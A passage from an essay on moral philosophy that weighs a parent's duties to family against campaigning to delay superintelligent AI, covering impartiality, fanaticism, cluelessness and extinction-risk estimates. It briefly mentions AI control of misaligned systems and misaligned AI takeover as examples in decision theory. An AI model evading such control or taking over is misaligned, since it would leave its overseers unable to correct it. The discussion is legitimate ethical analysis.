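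On this principle, the mother should campaign until another evening away would harm her family as much as it helped everyone else. If a year of evenings saves 80 lives in expectation, she will probably never reach that point. Singer also offered a weaker principle, which requires people to help only when they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Under it, she would have to give up the evenings she spends watching television, but probably not those she spends reading to her children. Singer's examples are rescues that will almost certainly work. Applying either principle to a campaign means assuming that a tiny chance of saving billions of people is as good as the certainty of saving 80.

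Bernard Williams thought that impartial theories make people reason about love in the wrong way. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. The man might reason that she is his wife, and that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations. Williams called this "one thought too many". His wife would hope that he simply thought of her. Likewise, a mother who stays home with a sick child only after checking that it's permissible has missed something about being a mother. But only one other life is at stake in Williams's example, so it doesn't show that the man should save his wife if 80 strangers would drown as a result. The example also differs from most evenings at home, when nobody in the family needs rescuing.

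Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, denied that people should want to be as morally good as possible. A person that good would have no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand. If she gave these up gladly, one would wonder whether she had ever loved them, and if she gave them up with regret, one might suspect her of self-hatred or a morbid fear of damnation. Wolf accepted that such a saint would be morally better than other people, but argued that someone "may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral", because morality is only one of the standards by which to judge a life.

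So the mother could agree with Singer about what morality requires and still have good reasons to stay at home. Wolf gave no rule for how to weigh those reasons, and doubted that anyone could find one. In *Saints*, Adams (1984) objected that real saints are often eccentric and unusually joyful, rather than bland. His objection weakens Wolf's portrait of the saint more than her main claim, since even a joyful saint has limited time.

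### A permission to favour one's own

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, first published in 1982, Scheffler (1994) made room for personal commitments within morality. He proposed that people may give their own interests and projects, say, *M* times the weight an impartial observer would. They may always do what is best overall, but they have to do it only if the gain to others is more than *M* times their own loss. As Bennett (1989) pointed out in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, this covers everything a person naturally wants, including the welfare of someone she loves, so it isn't merely a permission to be selfish.

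Whether it lets the mother spend her evenings at home depends on the size of *M*. Suppose an hour of her company is worth as much to her family as an extra hour of life. A year of campaigning then takes the equivalent of 300 hours of life from them. If the campaigning saves 80 people who each live another 40 years, those people gain 28 million hours. She may stay at home only if *M* is at least 93,000, which means valuing an hour with her children as much as ten years of a stranger's life.

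| Extra weight she gives her family (*M*) | Smallest cut in extinction risk that would oblige her to campaign |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1 in 9 trillion |
| 100 | 1 in 93 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 930 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 9 million |

A multiplier that would be generous in ordinary life therefore gives her little protection when billions of lives are at stake. One could conclude either that she must campaign or that a multiplier is the wrong way to express the permission. Many people think there is a limit to what anyone has to give up, however much good it would do. In *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, Tim Mulgan revised Scheffler's permission so that the reasons to make a sacrifice don't grow in proportion to the good it does. On a view like this, the mother might owe only one evening a week.

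Scheffler argued that morality should reflect the fact that people naturally see the world from their own point of view. In *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, Shelly Kagan found this inadequate as a justification, along with two other philosophers' attempts. He has a point, because people naturally do many things that morality forbids. But Singer's principle also depends on an intuition, that we should save a child drowning in a pond, and the intuition that a parent may spend an evening with her children is at least as widespread.

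### Impartial people who love their families

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, argued that someone can accept an impartial ethics without calculating the consequences of every personal choice. In his best-known example, Juan and Linda are married but live in different cities. When Linda sounds low, Juan buys an extra plane ticket to see her, though the money could have helped to dig a well in a village suffering from drought. Railton thinks Juan may be right to be the kind of person who does this, even if the well would have done more good, because a person who could easily skip the trip might love people less and do less good over a lifetime. Juan acts out of love for Linda, but he would try to change how he lives if he came to believe it was morally indefensible.

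The mother can take the same approach. She doesn't have to justify each bedtime story, but from time to time she should ask whether her life as a whole does enough good. But Railton's defence depends on the facts. If campaigning two evenings a week would save 80 lives a year, and she could keep it up without becoming a colder person, then by his theory she should do it.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) objected that an impartial person is still ready to end a friendship if it stops being for the best, and that this readiness is incompatible with real friendship. This seems too strong, since most people would end a friendship if it required them to do something terrible, and nobody thinks that makes them bad friends. *The Alienation Objection* describes another reply to Williams, that caring about everyone's welfare consists of caring about particular people. On this view, the mother who reads to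 her son for his sake is doing part of what impartial ethics requires. This answers the complaint about her motives, but her son and the work of helping others still compete for her time.

### What a campaign does for two children

Parents who worry about AI often say they work on it for their children. In a 2022 debate, Rob Bensinger wrote that a parent who wants her children to go to college should save money for it and also look for ways to reduce the chance that AI kills them first. He thought that how long and how happily today's children live depends almost entirely on how the arrival of advanced AI turns out.

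This may be true, but the mother also needs to know how much she can reduce the risk. Suppose her year of campaigning lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. In expectation, that saves 80 of the 8 billion people alive, but only 0.00000002 of a life among her own two children. If each child would otherwise live another 75 years, they gain an average of 47 seconds between them. The United States has a little over one road death for every 100 million miles driven, so she could protect her children about as well by driving them a mile or two less.

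One in 100 million is not an especially pessimistic figure. Dickens estimates that each letter to Congress has a one-in-2.2-million chance of changing the result when a bill is about to come to a vote. If the bill would delay superintelligence by a year and so lower the risk by one percentage point, the mother could reach one in 100 million with just over two letters. But if the bill has three more stages to pass, with a one-in-ten chance at each, she would need 2,200 letters and would have to spend her evenings persuading other people to write.

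Even people with far more influence can do little for their own families this way. On the same assumptions, a government official who makes a year's delay one percentage point more likely would save 800,000 lives in expectation, while her two children would gain five and a half days.

Parents who love their children have a very strong reason to want the danger gone, but that love gives them only a weak reason to give up time with their children to fight it. A parent who could remove a 10% risk of extinction by herself would save an expected 0.2 lives among her two children, and would probably spend years on it for their sake alone. A parent who can reduce the risk only slightly may love her children just as much, but almost all the good she can do goes to strangers. If she gives up her evenings, her reason has to be mostly concern for other people.

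### Doing one's share

If a million parents campaigned and each lowered the risk by one in 100 million, together they would lower it by one percentage point. The mother's two children would then gain 18 months of expected life between them in return for 300 hours of her time, a trade any parent should be glad to make. But each parent does even better for her own children by staying at home while the other 999,999 campaign, and if they all reason this way, nobody campaigns.

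Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). When every parent gives priority to her own children, all the children can end up worse off than if no parent had. He thought this was a reason to revise ordinary morality, so that parents ought to do what is best for all the children, at least when enough others will do the same. This gives the mother a strong reason to support arrangements that bind everyone, such as a law or a tax that pays for safety work, and a reason to join a campaign that has a real chance of becoming large.

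Fairness may give her another reason. If other parents are already giving up evenings for something that will protect her children too, she arguably shouldn't leave all the work to them. This reason applies even if her help wouldn't change the outcome, just as someone can owe a share of the cost of a neighbourhood flood wall that would go up without her. But millions of people could take on the work, so her fair share might be only a few hours a year.

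Singer rejected that limit. He agreed that if everyone actually gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees in Bengal and nobody would have to give more. When most people give nothing, however, someone who stops at £5 lets people starve when she could have fed them. Singer is convincing about how much good further giving would do, but his argument would again require nearly all her evenings, which the appeal to fairness had seemed to prevent.

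Some people also campaign out of solidarity, because they don't want to be people who did nothing, or because they want their children to see them try. These are good reasons to go to a march or write a letter, but they don't show that delay is more important than other causes, and going to one march may satisfy these motives as well as going to fifty. They also depend on the campaign being worthwhile, since solidarity with a harmful campaign adds to the harm. People who build AI for a living may have stronger duties than the mother does.

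### Why people need humanity to continue

People also have a stake in human survival that has nothing to do with their relatives. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, which he took from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but no more babies are born. Scheffler expected people in either situation to lose interest in much of what they now do. There would be little point in starting a long search for a cure for cancer, and they might also see less point in reforming a school, writing a history book or keeping up a tradition.

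He drew the surprising conclusion that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. His reasoning was that people manage to live contentedly knowing that everyone now alive will die, but would be much more distressed to learn that nobody would come after them.

In replies published with the lectures, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that friendship, music and relief from pain would still be worth having in a doomed world, and Wolf suggested that people might find meaning in looking after each other. Both seem right about some activities, but Scheffler needs to show only that much of what people value depends on there being a future. He is also predicting how people would feel, and some might get over the news faster than he expected.

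Anyone who finds the argument convincing has a reason to fear extinction that doesn't require valuing all future people equally. The mother might be a teacher or a nurse who hopes that others will carry on her work. But this reason has the same weakness as love for her children. If the continuation of humanity matters as much to her as the 40 years she has left to live, raising its chance by one in 100 million is worth about 13 seconds of her life. To get a larger figure, she has to value humanity's survival for the sake of everyone it would benefit, which is the impartial concern she started with.

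Even a superintelligence that worked perfectly would end some of these projects. A cancer researcher who has spent her life looking for a cure may feel some loss if an AI finds it first, however glad she is for the patients. One writer puts the chance of everyone dying within 20 years at more than half, but still expects to live far longer and better on average than in a world without AI, because AI might bring about a utopia. The writer nevertheless mourns the ordinary life that AI will probably take away. Such losses are a reason to want some delay even if superintelligence is safe, but a small one compared with the lives a safe superintelligence might save.

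### Children and ageing parents

Love for relatives can be a reason to oppose delay as well as to support it. In Bostrom's timing model, earlier launches are better for the old and later ones for the young. A grandmother who would prefer an early launch for her own sake may accept a later one because her grandchildren have time to wait for a safer system. But her adult daughter may want an earlier launch than she would choose for herself, because her mother might not live to see a later one. Bostrom thinks the two effects roughly cancel. He found no clear pattern for friends, since the very old have often outlived theirs and the very young have not yet made many.

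Even if the effects cancel out across a whole population, individual families may still have a strong interest for or against delay. Suppose a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a successful superintelligence would make old people healthy again. Each of the mother's children becomes about one point more likely to survive, because very few young children die in a given year. An 80-year-old grandmother has about a 5% chance of dying during the delay, so her chance of survival falls by about four points. Adding up the changes for two children and the grandmother, the family is two points worse off. If the grandmother is 65, with a 1.5% chance of dying that year, the family is a point and a half better off.

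These sums count every relative equally. If the mother cares more than twice as much about each child's survival as about her own mother's, she should favour the delay even when the grandmother is 80, and many grandmothers would agree. Bostrom's cancellation assumes that people care about their parents as much as about their children. If most people care more about their children, love for relatives favours a somewhat longer delay. Bostrom identifies another small effect in the same direction, which he calls subtle. A policymaker who gives extra weight to old people because they have less time left should give some extra weight to those they love, who are mostly younger.

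### Whether to have children

People who expect superintelligence soon have to decide whether to have children. Their accounts come mostly from online forums, where worry about AI is much more common than elsewhere, so the accounts contain useful arguments but little evidence of what most people do.

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise argues that it is fair to have children because a reasonably happy life, even a short one, is better for the person who lives it than no life. Most children seem to her to have a pretty good time from about the age of one, so she thinks another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. She assumes that the worst outcome is death and not some kind of torture, and she advises people who are undecided about having children to think harder about the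 possibility of torture than she has.

In a separate debate, someone asked how parents could look at their children without already mourning them, and whether a child's happiness would be meaningless without a future. Several parents strongly disagreed. One, who has a toddler, remembered being happy as a child because of books and games, without thinking about the future. Another had worked for years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among some of the most pessimistic people in the field, and was having a child that year. But one parent had decided against a second child after raising their estimate of the chance of advanced AI by 2040 from 30% to over 70%, because a baby would have interfered with work on AI risk.

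One critic argued that it is wrong to create a child whom one expects to die early, since no parent would knowingly create a child who would get a fatal cancer at ten. Others saw a difference between a child who dies while her friends grow up and one who dies when everyone does. They also pointed out that about half of all children used to die before adulthood, so if a 50% risk made it wrong to have a child, it would have been wrong for most of history. Many people did accept such odds, but they may have been wrong to, and most had much less choice. Someone else didn't want to love a child and be helpless to protect it, which is a good reason not to become a parent.

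Much of this disagreement comes from differing forecasts. The writer who mourned an ordinary life put the chance of being able to raise children to adulthood at 15%. A commenter put the chance that AI would kill the writer's family within 20 years at well below 1%, and saw no obstacle to having children. If the risk of extinction over the next 20 years is 10%, a child born today has roughly a 90% chance of growing up. Someone who believes that figure and wants children has little reason to forgo them for the child's sake.

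Having children also affects a parent's work. If 300 hours of campaigning save 80 lives and a child takes 1,500 hours a year, a campaigner who becomes a parent saves 400 fewer lives a year in expectation. Anyone who accepts these numbers and Singer's stronger principle should not have children. Wise thinks it is valid to put the work first, and equally valid to say, "I'm allowed to make significant personal decisions how I want". She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers, and suggests spending a lot on childcare as a compromise. She also thinks it would be corrosive if people in the field came to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication.

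Some people plan to wait until superintelligence has arrived safely and have children then. Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, warned against this from experience. Around 2016 she badly wanted a child but decided that she probably shouldn't have one, because AI might come soon and she could help make it safe. She thought the decision through with friends, and for a few years it seemed to have worked. Later she fell into what she called "a sort of bleached out depression" and struggled to care about anything, including the work. She believes that people who shelve their deepest personal goals can damage their ability to care in general. Her story is one case, and she can't know how she would have felt as a parent, but it should make people hesitate before assuming they can postpone such a wish without harm.

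### Emergencies, savings and careers

Salamon told this story while discussing a broader habit of putting parts of normal life on hold, which people had explained to her by saying that AI was an emergency. She proposed two tests of whether this makes sense. The first is how long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep may help someone with five hours to solve a problem, but not someone with a year. The second is how well people know what to do. A homeowner who will lose her house unless she makes the next payment can sensibly take extra shifts at a mind-numbing job. Someone who doesn't know what would help should protect her health, friendships and curiosity, because she may need them for something she can't foresee.

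In 2022 she thought that AI risk failed the second test badly, and that the most dangerous period could be two years away or more than thirty. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues have since made a short emergency look much more likely, and proposals for slowing AI have become more specific. An official with a good bill to draft might now reasonably work very long hours for a few months. Most people still have no such clear task, and for them AI risk still fails the second test.

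She also thought people should be suspicious of anything presented as an emergency. A message to drop everything and pass it on will spread whether or not it is true. She recommended treating a demand for urgent action much like a request for money, and taking the time to check it.

Even someone who firmly believes in short timelines should usually adjust her plans rather than abandon them. Suppose a 30-year-old expects to work for 40 years and then live for another 20, with no pension or interest, and each doubling of her spending does her about the same amount of good. If she is sure she will need her savings, she should save a third of her income. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill her or make everyone rich before she retires, she should save a fifth. At a 90% chance, she should still save about 5%, because being destitute at 70 would be much worse than having missed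 some holidays.

A degree that helps a career only after ten years is likewise worth less to someone who expects AI to do the job by then, though she may also enjoy the study or learn something useful from it. Wise compares today's parents to people who trained their children as blacksmiths in 1750, and notes that those parents were right at the time because factories were still decades away. One of her friends tries to keep her own children from building their self-image around a career. A reader of Wise's essay hopes to leave his children money and teach them practical repairs, in case it becomes much harder to get ahead by working.

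Most of the people in these discussions have changed surprisingly little. Wise keeps her children in school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She tries to be "more grasshopper, less ant", which means more hugs, more fun and more travel, even when the children miss some school. Another parent thought about it and decided to change nothing, since the children were happy and learning to master things alongside their friends. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on supplies and other precautions, then returning to the work of preventing a disaster.

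The case for changing little is that most of these choices are good in many possible futures. Time with children is valuable whether they have 5 years left or 1,400. Many groups have also given up their jobs and savings because they wrongly expected the world to end. This is a good argument against drastic and irreversible steps, such as cashing in a pension, but a weaker one against giving up two evenings a week, which the mother can take back whenever she likes.

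### Rest as a means to better work

People who accept a demanding ethics often defend their private lives by saying that they need rest, friends and family to work well. This is partly true. Salamon saw people burn out on internships that she thought did little for AI safety, and several people told her that working on AI safety or effective altruism had left them unable to enjoy a serious hobby.

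Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, disagreed with her about how much burnout is too much. He argued that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. It might be best for them to try 60 hours and leave the field if they can't sustain it, particularly if many more people will join later. Salamon replied that he would be right if everything depended on one engineering project that would be over in a year or two. Otherwise, she thinks, the field needs people who grow wiser over time and notice when a project no longer makes sense, and exhausted people are bad at this.

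The disagreement is partly about when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who works 35 hours a week needs about 20 months to match the total hours of someone who works 60 hours a week for a year and then quits. If the important decisions will all be made within a year, the practical argument favours working to exhaustion, unless tired people do much worse work. But it would be odd if a parent's right to put her children to bed depended on whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2029.

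Another participant in the debate asked for evidence that an hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair does more for AI safety than an hour spent thinking about AI safety. Nobody can show this for most hobbies. Some rest surely helps, but the amount that makes a person most productive is probably much less than the amount a good life includes. Wolf made the same point about a utilitarian who carefully rations his leisure. He could allow himself only a little, and he could love his hobby only if he was ready to drop it.

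The practical argument fails when caring for someone makes a person's work worse. A campaigner whose mother is dying may spend three months at her bedside and come back exhausted and grieving. She has done less for the campaign than if she had kept working, and she will not make it up later. If she was right to go, it was because her mother needed her, and explaining why that was enough requires a reason like Williams's or Scheffler's.

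## Tiny probabilities and unknown consequences

When the bill still has three hurdles to clear, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, the nurse's $5,000 gift to the letter-writing campaign has about one chance in 11.6 million of causing a year's delay. If that delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, her gift has a one in 1.2 billion chance of preventing extinction. With 8 billion lives at stake, it saves about seven lives in expectation, leaving aside people who die during the delay. The same gift to a malaria charity would save one. Expected value therefore favours the campaign, even though her gift to it will almost certainly save no one, and someone the charity would have saved will die.

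### Two probabilities

Sceptics often compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a story that Bostrom told in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the mugger can promise one large enough to make up for the low probability, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

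This objection to worrying about AI fails if the probability of catastrophe is several percent or more. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than that, and hardly anyone would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. A critic who replies that the true risk is tiny is disagreeing about the evidence. But the nurse's own chance of making a difference, one in 1.2 billion, is tiny even if she is right that AI is dangerous.

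Voters also act on tiny chances of making a difference. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a vote for that candidate has an expected value of $500 to the country. Few people would call it fanatical to vote for that reason, and the nurse has a better chance of causing a delay than the voter has of deciding the election.

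Her chance is small partly because she is one contributor among many, as a voter is. Even if she could pay for the whole campaign, the bill would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of clearing its hurdles, and the delay a one-in-100 chance of making the difference between extinction and survival, for a combined chance of one in 100,000. With an even chance at each hurdle, the combined chance would be one in 800, which looks much more like ordinary politics. Pascal's case is different because a million people who gave the mugger their wallets would be no more likely to see a reward than he would be alone.

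### A sure good against a tiny chance

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of an enormous good can outweigh any certain, moderate good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) illustrates it with a donor who has $2,000. She can prevent one death from malaria with certainty, or fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and it still would if $2,000 spent on malaria saved a billion people.

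The table compares the nurse's choice with a made-up long shot.

| Option | Chance of success | Lives saved or created | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | Certain | 1 | 1 |
| Pause campaign, people now alive | 1 in 1.2 billion | 8 billion | 7 |
| Pause campaign, with 10²⁴ future lives | 1 in 1.2 billion | 10²⁴ | 800 trillion |
| Speculative physics | 1 in 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ | 10³⁰ |

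A consistent fanatic has little reason to stop at delaying AI, because someone can always propose a less likely project with a larger payoff. Even a small chance of an infinite payoff has a higher expected value than any finite good. Supporters of delay who rely on astronomical numbers therefore need to explain why they don't fund physics research instead. Those who count only the 8 billion people now alive are less vulnerable to this objection, because nobody can inflate that number. According to an online *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the strongest objections to strong longtermism.

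Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming that people should maximise expected value. He starts with saving one life for certain, then offers a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion instead. This seems an excellent exchange. The next one lowers the chance of success by a millionth of its value and again greatly increases the number of lives it could save. After about 14 million exchanges, the chance is below one in a million, and further exchanges can make it as low as one likes. If every exchange is an improvement, the last gamble must be better than saving one life for certain. To reject this conclusion, one has to say that at some point no number of lives could make up for losing a millionth of the remaining chance. Wilkinson admits that some people will find this easier to accept than fanaticism.

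He thinks they face worse problems. One way to avoid fanaticism is to suppose that each extra life adds less value the more good lives there have been, so that total value never passes a ceiling. But then the value of saving someone today depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, and a donor might need to study Egyptology before choosing a charity. She might also know that she would choose the long shot whatever she learned about the past, yet have to choose the safe option until she learned it. These are real problems, but a donor could reasonably prefer a theory that has them to one that lets a billion people die for a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance.

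### Ignoring small chances

The obvious alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, while the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about one in two quadrillion. Under Buffon's threshold, the nurse should forget the campaign and Americans should not vote for president just to affect the result, but both chances are well above Monton's threshold and would count.

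Wilkinson answers several arguments for such a rule. One is that fanaticism is absurd on its face. He replies that people have terrible intuitions about small probabilities, and cites an experiment in which many refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The experiment shows that people misjudge a 1% chance, but it is weaker evidence that they misjudge a chance of one in a billion. Another argument is that nobody can measure probabilities exactly, so any sensible rule must let people round a tiny one down to zero. Wilkinson objects that the new cut-off would need a margin of error too, and so would the one after that, until people could ignore everything.

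Monton argues that maximising expected value works well in the long run, but that people live only once and don't get enough gambles for their luck to average out. Wilkinson thinks this matters less in morality, because how the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, and long shots will succeed if enough people take them. He is right about gambles whose outcomes are independent. But a million gifts supporting the same bill all fail if the bill does, and every gift to positronium research would fail if we live in a universe where it can't work.

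Ignoring small chances is also harmful when many people do it. If ten million people each ignore a one-in-ten-million chance of passing a good law, nobody acts and the law fails. A better rule might apply the cut-off to the whole campaign. Under that version of Buffon's rule, the nurse should give to the campaign if its bill has an even chance at each hurdle, but not if the chance at each is one in ten.

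### Reasons on both sides

The calculations so far depend on the assumption that delay would do good. Cluelessness is being unable to say whether an act's total consequences are good or bad in expectation. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes a simple form, which she thinks is harmless, from a complex one.

Simple cluelessness arises because trivial acts have huge, unpredictable effects. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That changes which children they conceive, and therefore everything those children do. One of them could become a murderous dictator. These effects don't fade with time, and they are unlikely to actually cancel out. But not helping the woman is just as likely to produce a dictator, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation, and the helper can decide based on the effects she can foresee.

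Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect large, systematic effects in both directions, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is malaria nets. Saving a child changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good for everyone else and that it is bad for them. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we have no justification for assuming that the effects cancel out. A donor who gives up on delaying superintelligent AI because the consequences are too uncertain therefore can't assume that the consequences of funding nets are any less uncertain.

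Delay has the same structure. It gives researchers and legislators more time, but it can also let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a year's delay cuts existential risk by five percentage points if the optimistic account is right, and adds one point if the pessimistic account is right. Delay is then good on balance for anyone who gives the optimistic account more than a one-in-six chance. If someone's evidence is compatible with any chance from 30% to 80%, the expected cut in risk ranges from 0.8 to 3.8 points, so she can be confident that delay helps. If her evidence is compatible with any chance from 10% to 60%, the expected effect ranges from a 0.4-point increase in risk to a 2.6-point cut, and she is clueless about whether delay helps. A plausible story about a pause backfiring is therefore not enough to make someone clueless.

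Greaves explores the idea that a clueless person should have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. On the most permissive rule she considers, an act is allowed unless some other act is better on every probability in the set. A clueless person would then be allowed to campaign for delay, campaign against it or do neither. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that many effective altruist rankings are hard to reconcile with this kind of rule. Greaves also takes seriously a simpler view, that people should settle on one probability as best they can and act on it, even when they are clueless.

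### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, arguing that people can describe the future only in coarse categories such as "misaligned AI takes over", which cover outcomes of very different value, and that some important possibilities have never occurred to anyone. He thinks one strategy is better than another on impartial grounds only if it is better under every reasonable way of filling in the details, and he doubts that any strategy meets this standard.

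DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, which means keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned. This work might prevent a takeover, but it might also make companies complacent. He also thinks it unclear whether humans would do better than misaligned AIs at settling space. He lets the effect of AI control range from lowering the chance of a takeover by two percentage points to raising it by one. He took the numbers "out of thin air", but argues that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. Greaves and MacAskill, by contrast, don't think any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for strong longtermism.

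In his summary *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that to prefer an act for its total consequences, people must in some sense expect that a far better reasoner with the same evidence would prefer it too. He argues that their picture of the consequences is too coarse to justify that expectation, whichever two acts they compare. If so, altruists have no impartial reason to choose delay over malaria nets, or either over doing nothing.

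The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collected about thirty replies from a competition that drew 76 essays. Aldred (2026) reports in *Results* that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds and withheld a prize of up to $50,000.

A commenter on *Cluelessness* argued that the problem is irrelevant to decisions, because if DiGiovanni is right, it doesn't matter what anyone does, so people may as well act as if he is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, would still apply. If the mother with two young children loses her impartial reasons for campaigning, she still has her reasons for putting the children to bed, so the more she believes DiGiovanni, the more evenings she should spend at home.

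Others point out that people overlook possibilities in every decision and still choose sensibly. DiGiovanni thinks altruists face this problem to a greater degree, because they understand the far future very poorly and keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions. His argument is more convincing about the next million years than about the next twenty. Whether a pause would let a rival country catch up, for example, is hard to predict, but skilled forecasters do better than chance on similar questions.

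In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) suggests looking for the point at which a justified preference becomes arbitrary. The first case in the series is a button that will certainly cause a catastrophe, and each later case adds a few uncertainties and ways to backfire. Almost everyone would stop a company from launching an AI that was certain to kill them, and most would probably do so at a 50% risk. A letter to Congress comes much later in the series. DiGiovanni has to make the bold claim that the preference becomes arbitrary before the series reaches any choice that people really face.

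In the winning essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley accepts that people should use sets of probabilities but denies that this leaves them without guidance. Suppose one act saves 100 lives if delay is helpful, another saves 100 if delay is harmful, and a third saves 40 either way. If the chance that delay helps could be anything from 10% to 90%, no act is better than another at every probability in that range. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two saves 50 lives on average whatever the chance is, so choosing the third is a mistake. Thornley recommends choosing an act that is best on at least one probability in the set. Campaigning for delay could qualify, but so could campaigning against it. One of the judges objected that staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one probability and terrible on another, which favours leaving to push for a pause.

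Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, proposes that preferences should come in degrees. One of its measures divides the gap between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the clueless person above, whose range ran from −0.4 to 2.6 points, delay scores 0.73 against doing nothing. A score of 1 would mean that delay was at least as good throughout. This seems a sensible way to describe a preference that is strong but not decisive. But if the lower end were −1.4, the score would drop to 0.3, and a judge complained that nobody can say where the ends are.

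The other second-place essay proposes ignoring effects whose direction nobody can judge and deciding based on whether the remaining effects are good or bad for each person. DiGiovanni thinks such an approach would arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. Delay could still be one of these causes, since it affects everyone now alive, but it might be good for a child and bad for her grandmother.

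### How far apart the estimates are

People also disagree about the risk itself. Yudkowsky's 99.5% is close to one extreme. A commenter on an essay in favour of a pause was near the other, guessing that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years, from any cause, is one in 10 million. The commenter expected people to overreact to AI, as they do to deaths caused by self-driving cars, and would be very surprised if a global pause did more good than harm.

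The table shows how much depends on this, assuming that a year's delay removes a tenth of the risk and that a safe superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies during the delay. It counts only people now alive.

| Risk of extinction | Lives saved by a year's delay, on balance | Chance of causing the delay that makes $5,000 as good as saving one life |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 790 million | 1 in 790 million |
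| 50% | 370 million | 1 in 370 million |
| 10% | 25 million | 1 in 25 million |
| 1% | −51 million | None |
| 1 in 10 million | −60 million | None |

The nurse's one chance in 11.6 million is enough if the risk is at least 10%. Helping the campaign does harm if the risk is below the level at which delay breaks even, which is about 7%, or 2.4% if superintelligence would have prevented only a third of the deaths.

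The figure for 99.5% probably overstates the value of a short delay. People who are nearly certain of doom tend to think that a year's research would achieve very little, which is why they want a much longer ban. If a year removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would save 79 million lives. Everyone would also live a year longer before the likely catastrophe, which is equivalent to 200 million lives of 40 years each.

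Counting future generations greatly lowers the break-even point. Even if the risk were only one in 10 million, removing a tenth of it would outweigh the loss of one year of a settled universe. But it would not outweigh an extra year of pandemic risk that a safe superintelligence might have ended, so a longtermist who shared the commenter's view could still oppose a pause.

Both extremes require great confidence. To put the risk at one in 10 million, the commenter must be at least 99.999% sure that people who put it at 1% are wrong. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemics alone is 45 times higher than the commenter's figure over the same period. Near-certainty of doom requires being right about several disputed questions at once. Someone who is 90% sure of the pessimistic answer to each of Kraus's three questions, about alignment, overthrow and human preparation, should be only 73%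 sure of all three answers if they are independent.

A reader who respects both camps might want to average their estimates, but the result depends heavily on the method. The ordinary average of 10% and one in 10 million is 5%. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer because it accounts for extreme ratios between estimates, is 0.01%. It is often better to average the value of acting than the risk. Someone who thinks 50% and one in 10 million are equally likely to be the right figure should expect a year's delay to save about 150 million lives, because the gain if the pessimists are right is much larger than the loss if they are wrong. This works only if the pessimists' estimate deserves half the weight. Otherwise anyone could change the result by announcing a frightening number, as the mugger does.

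### What scepticism about forecasts can show

Many people distrust all these estimates and prefer an outside view, which starts from how similar predictions have turned out. Past predictions that the world was about to end have all been wrong. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently makes another, but the record could not include a correct prediction, because nobody would have survived to write it down. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural disasters rarely cause extinction, but because superintelligent AI has never existed, that survival is almost no evidence about its risks.

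Forecasters with good records do give lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well on short-term questions, for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, while AI experts said 3%. Neither figure is high enough to justify a year's delay under the assumptions in the table, though the experts' figure would be if superintelligence prevented only a third of deaths. But the superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, and it did in 2025. Their skill on questions that resolve within a year or two may not carry over to the question of extinction by 2100.

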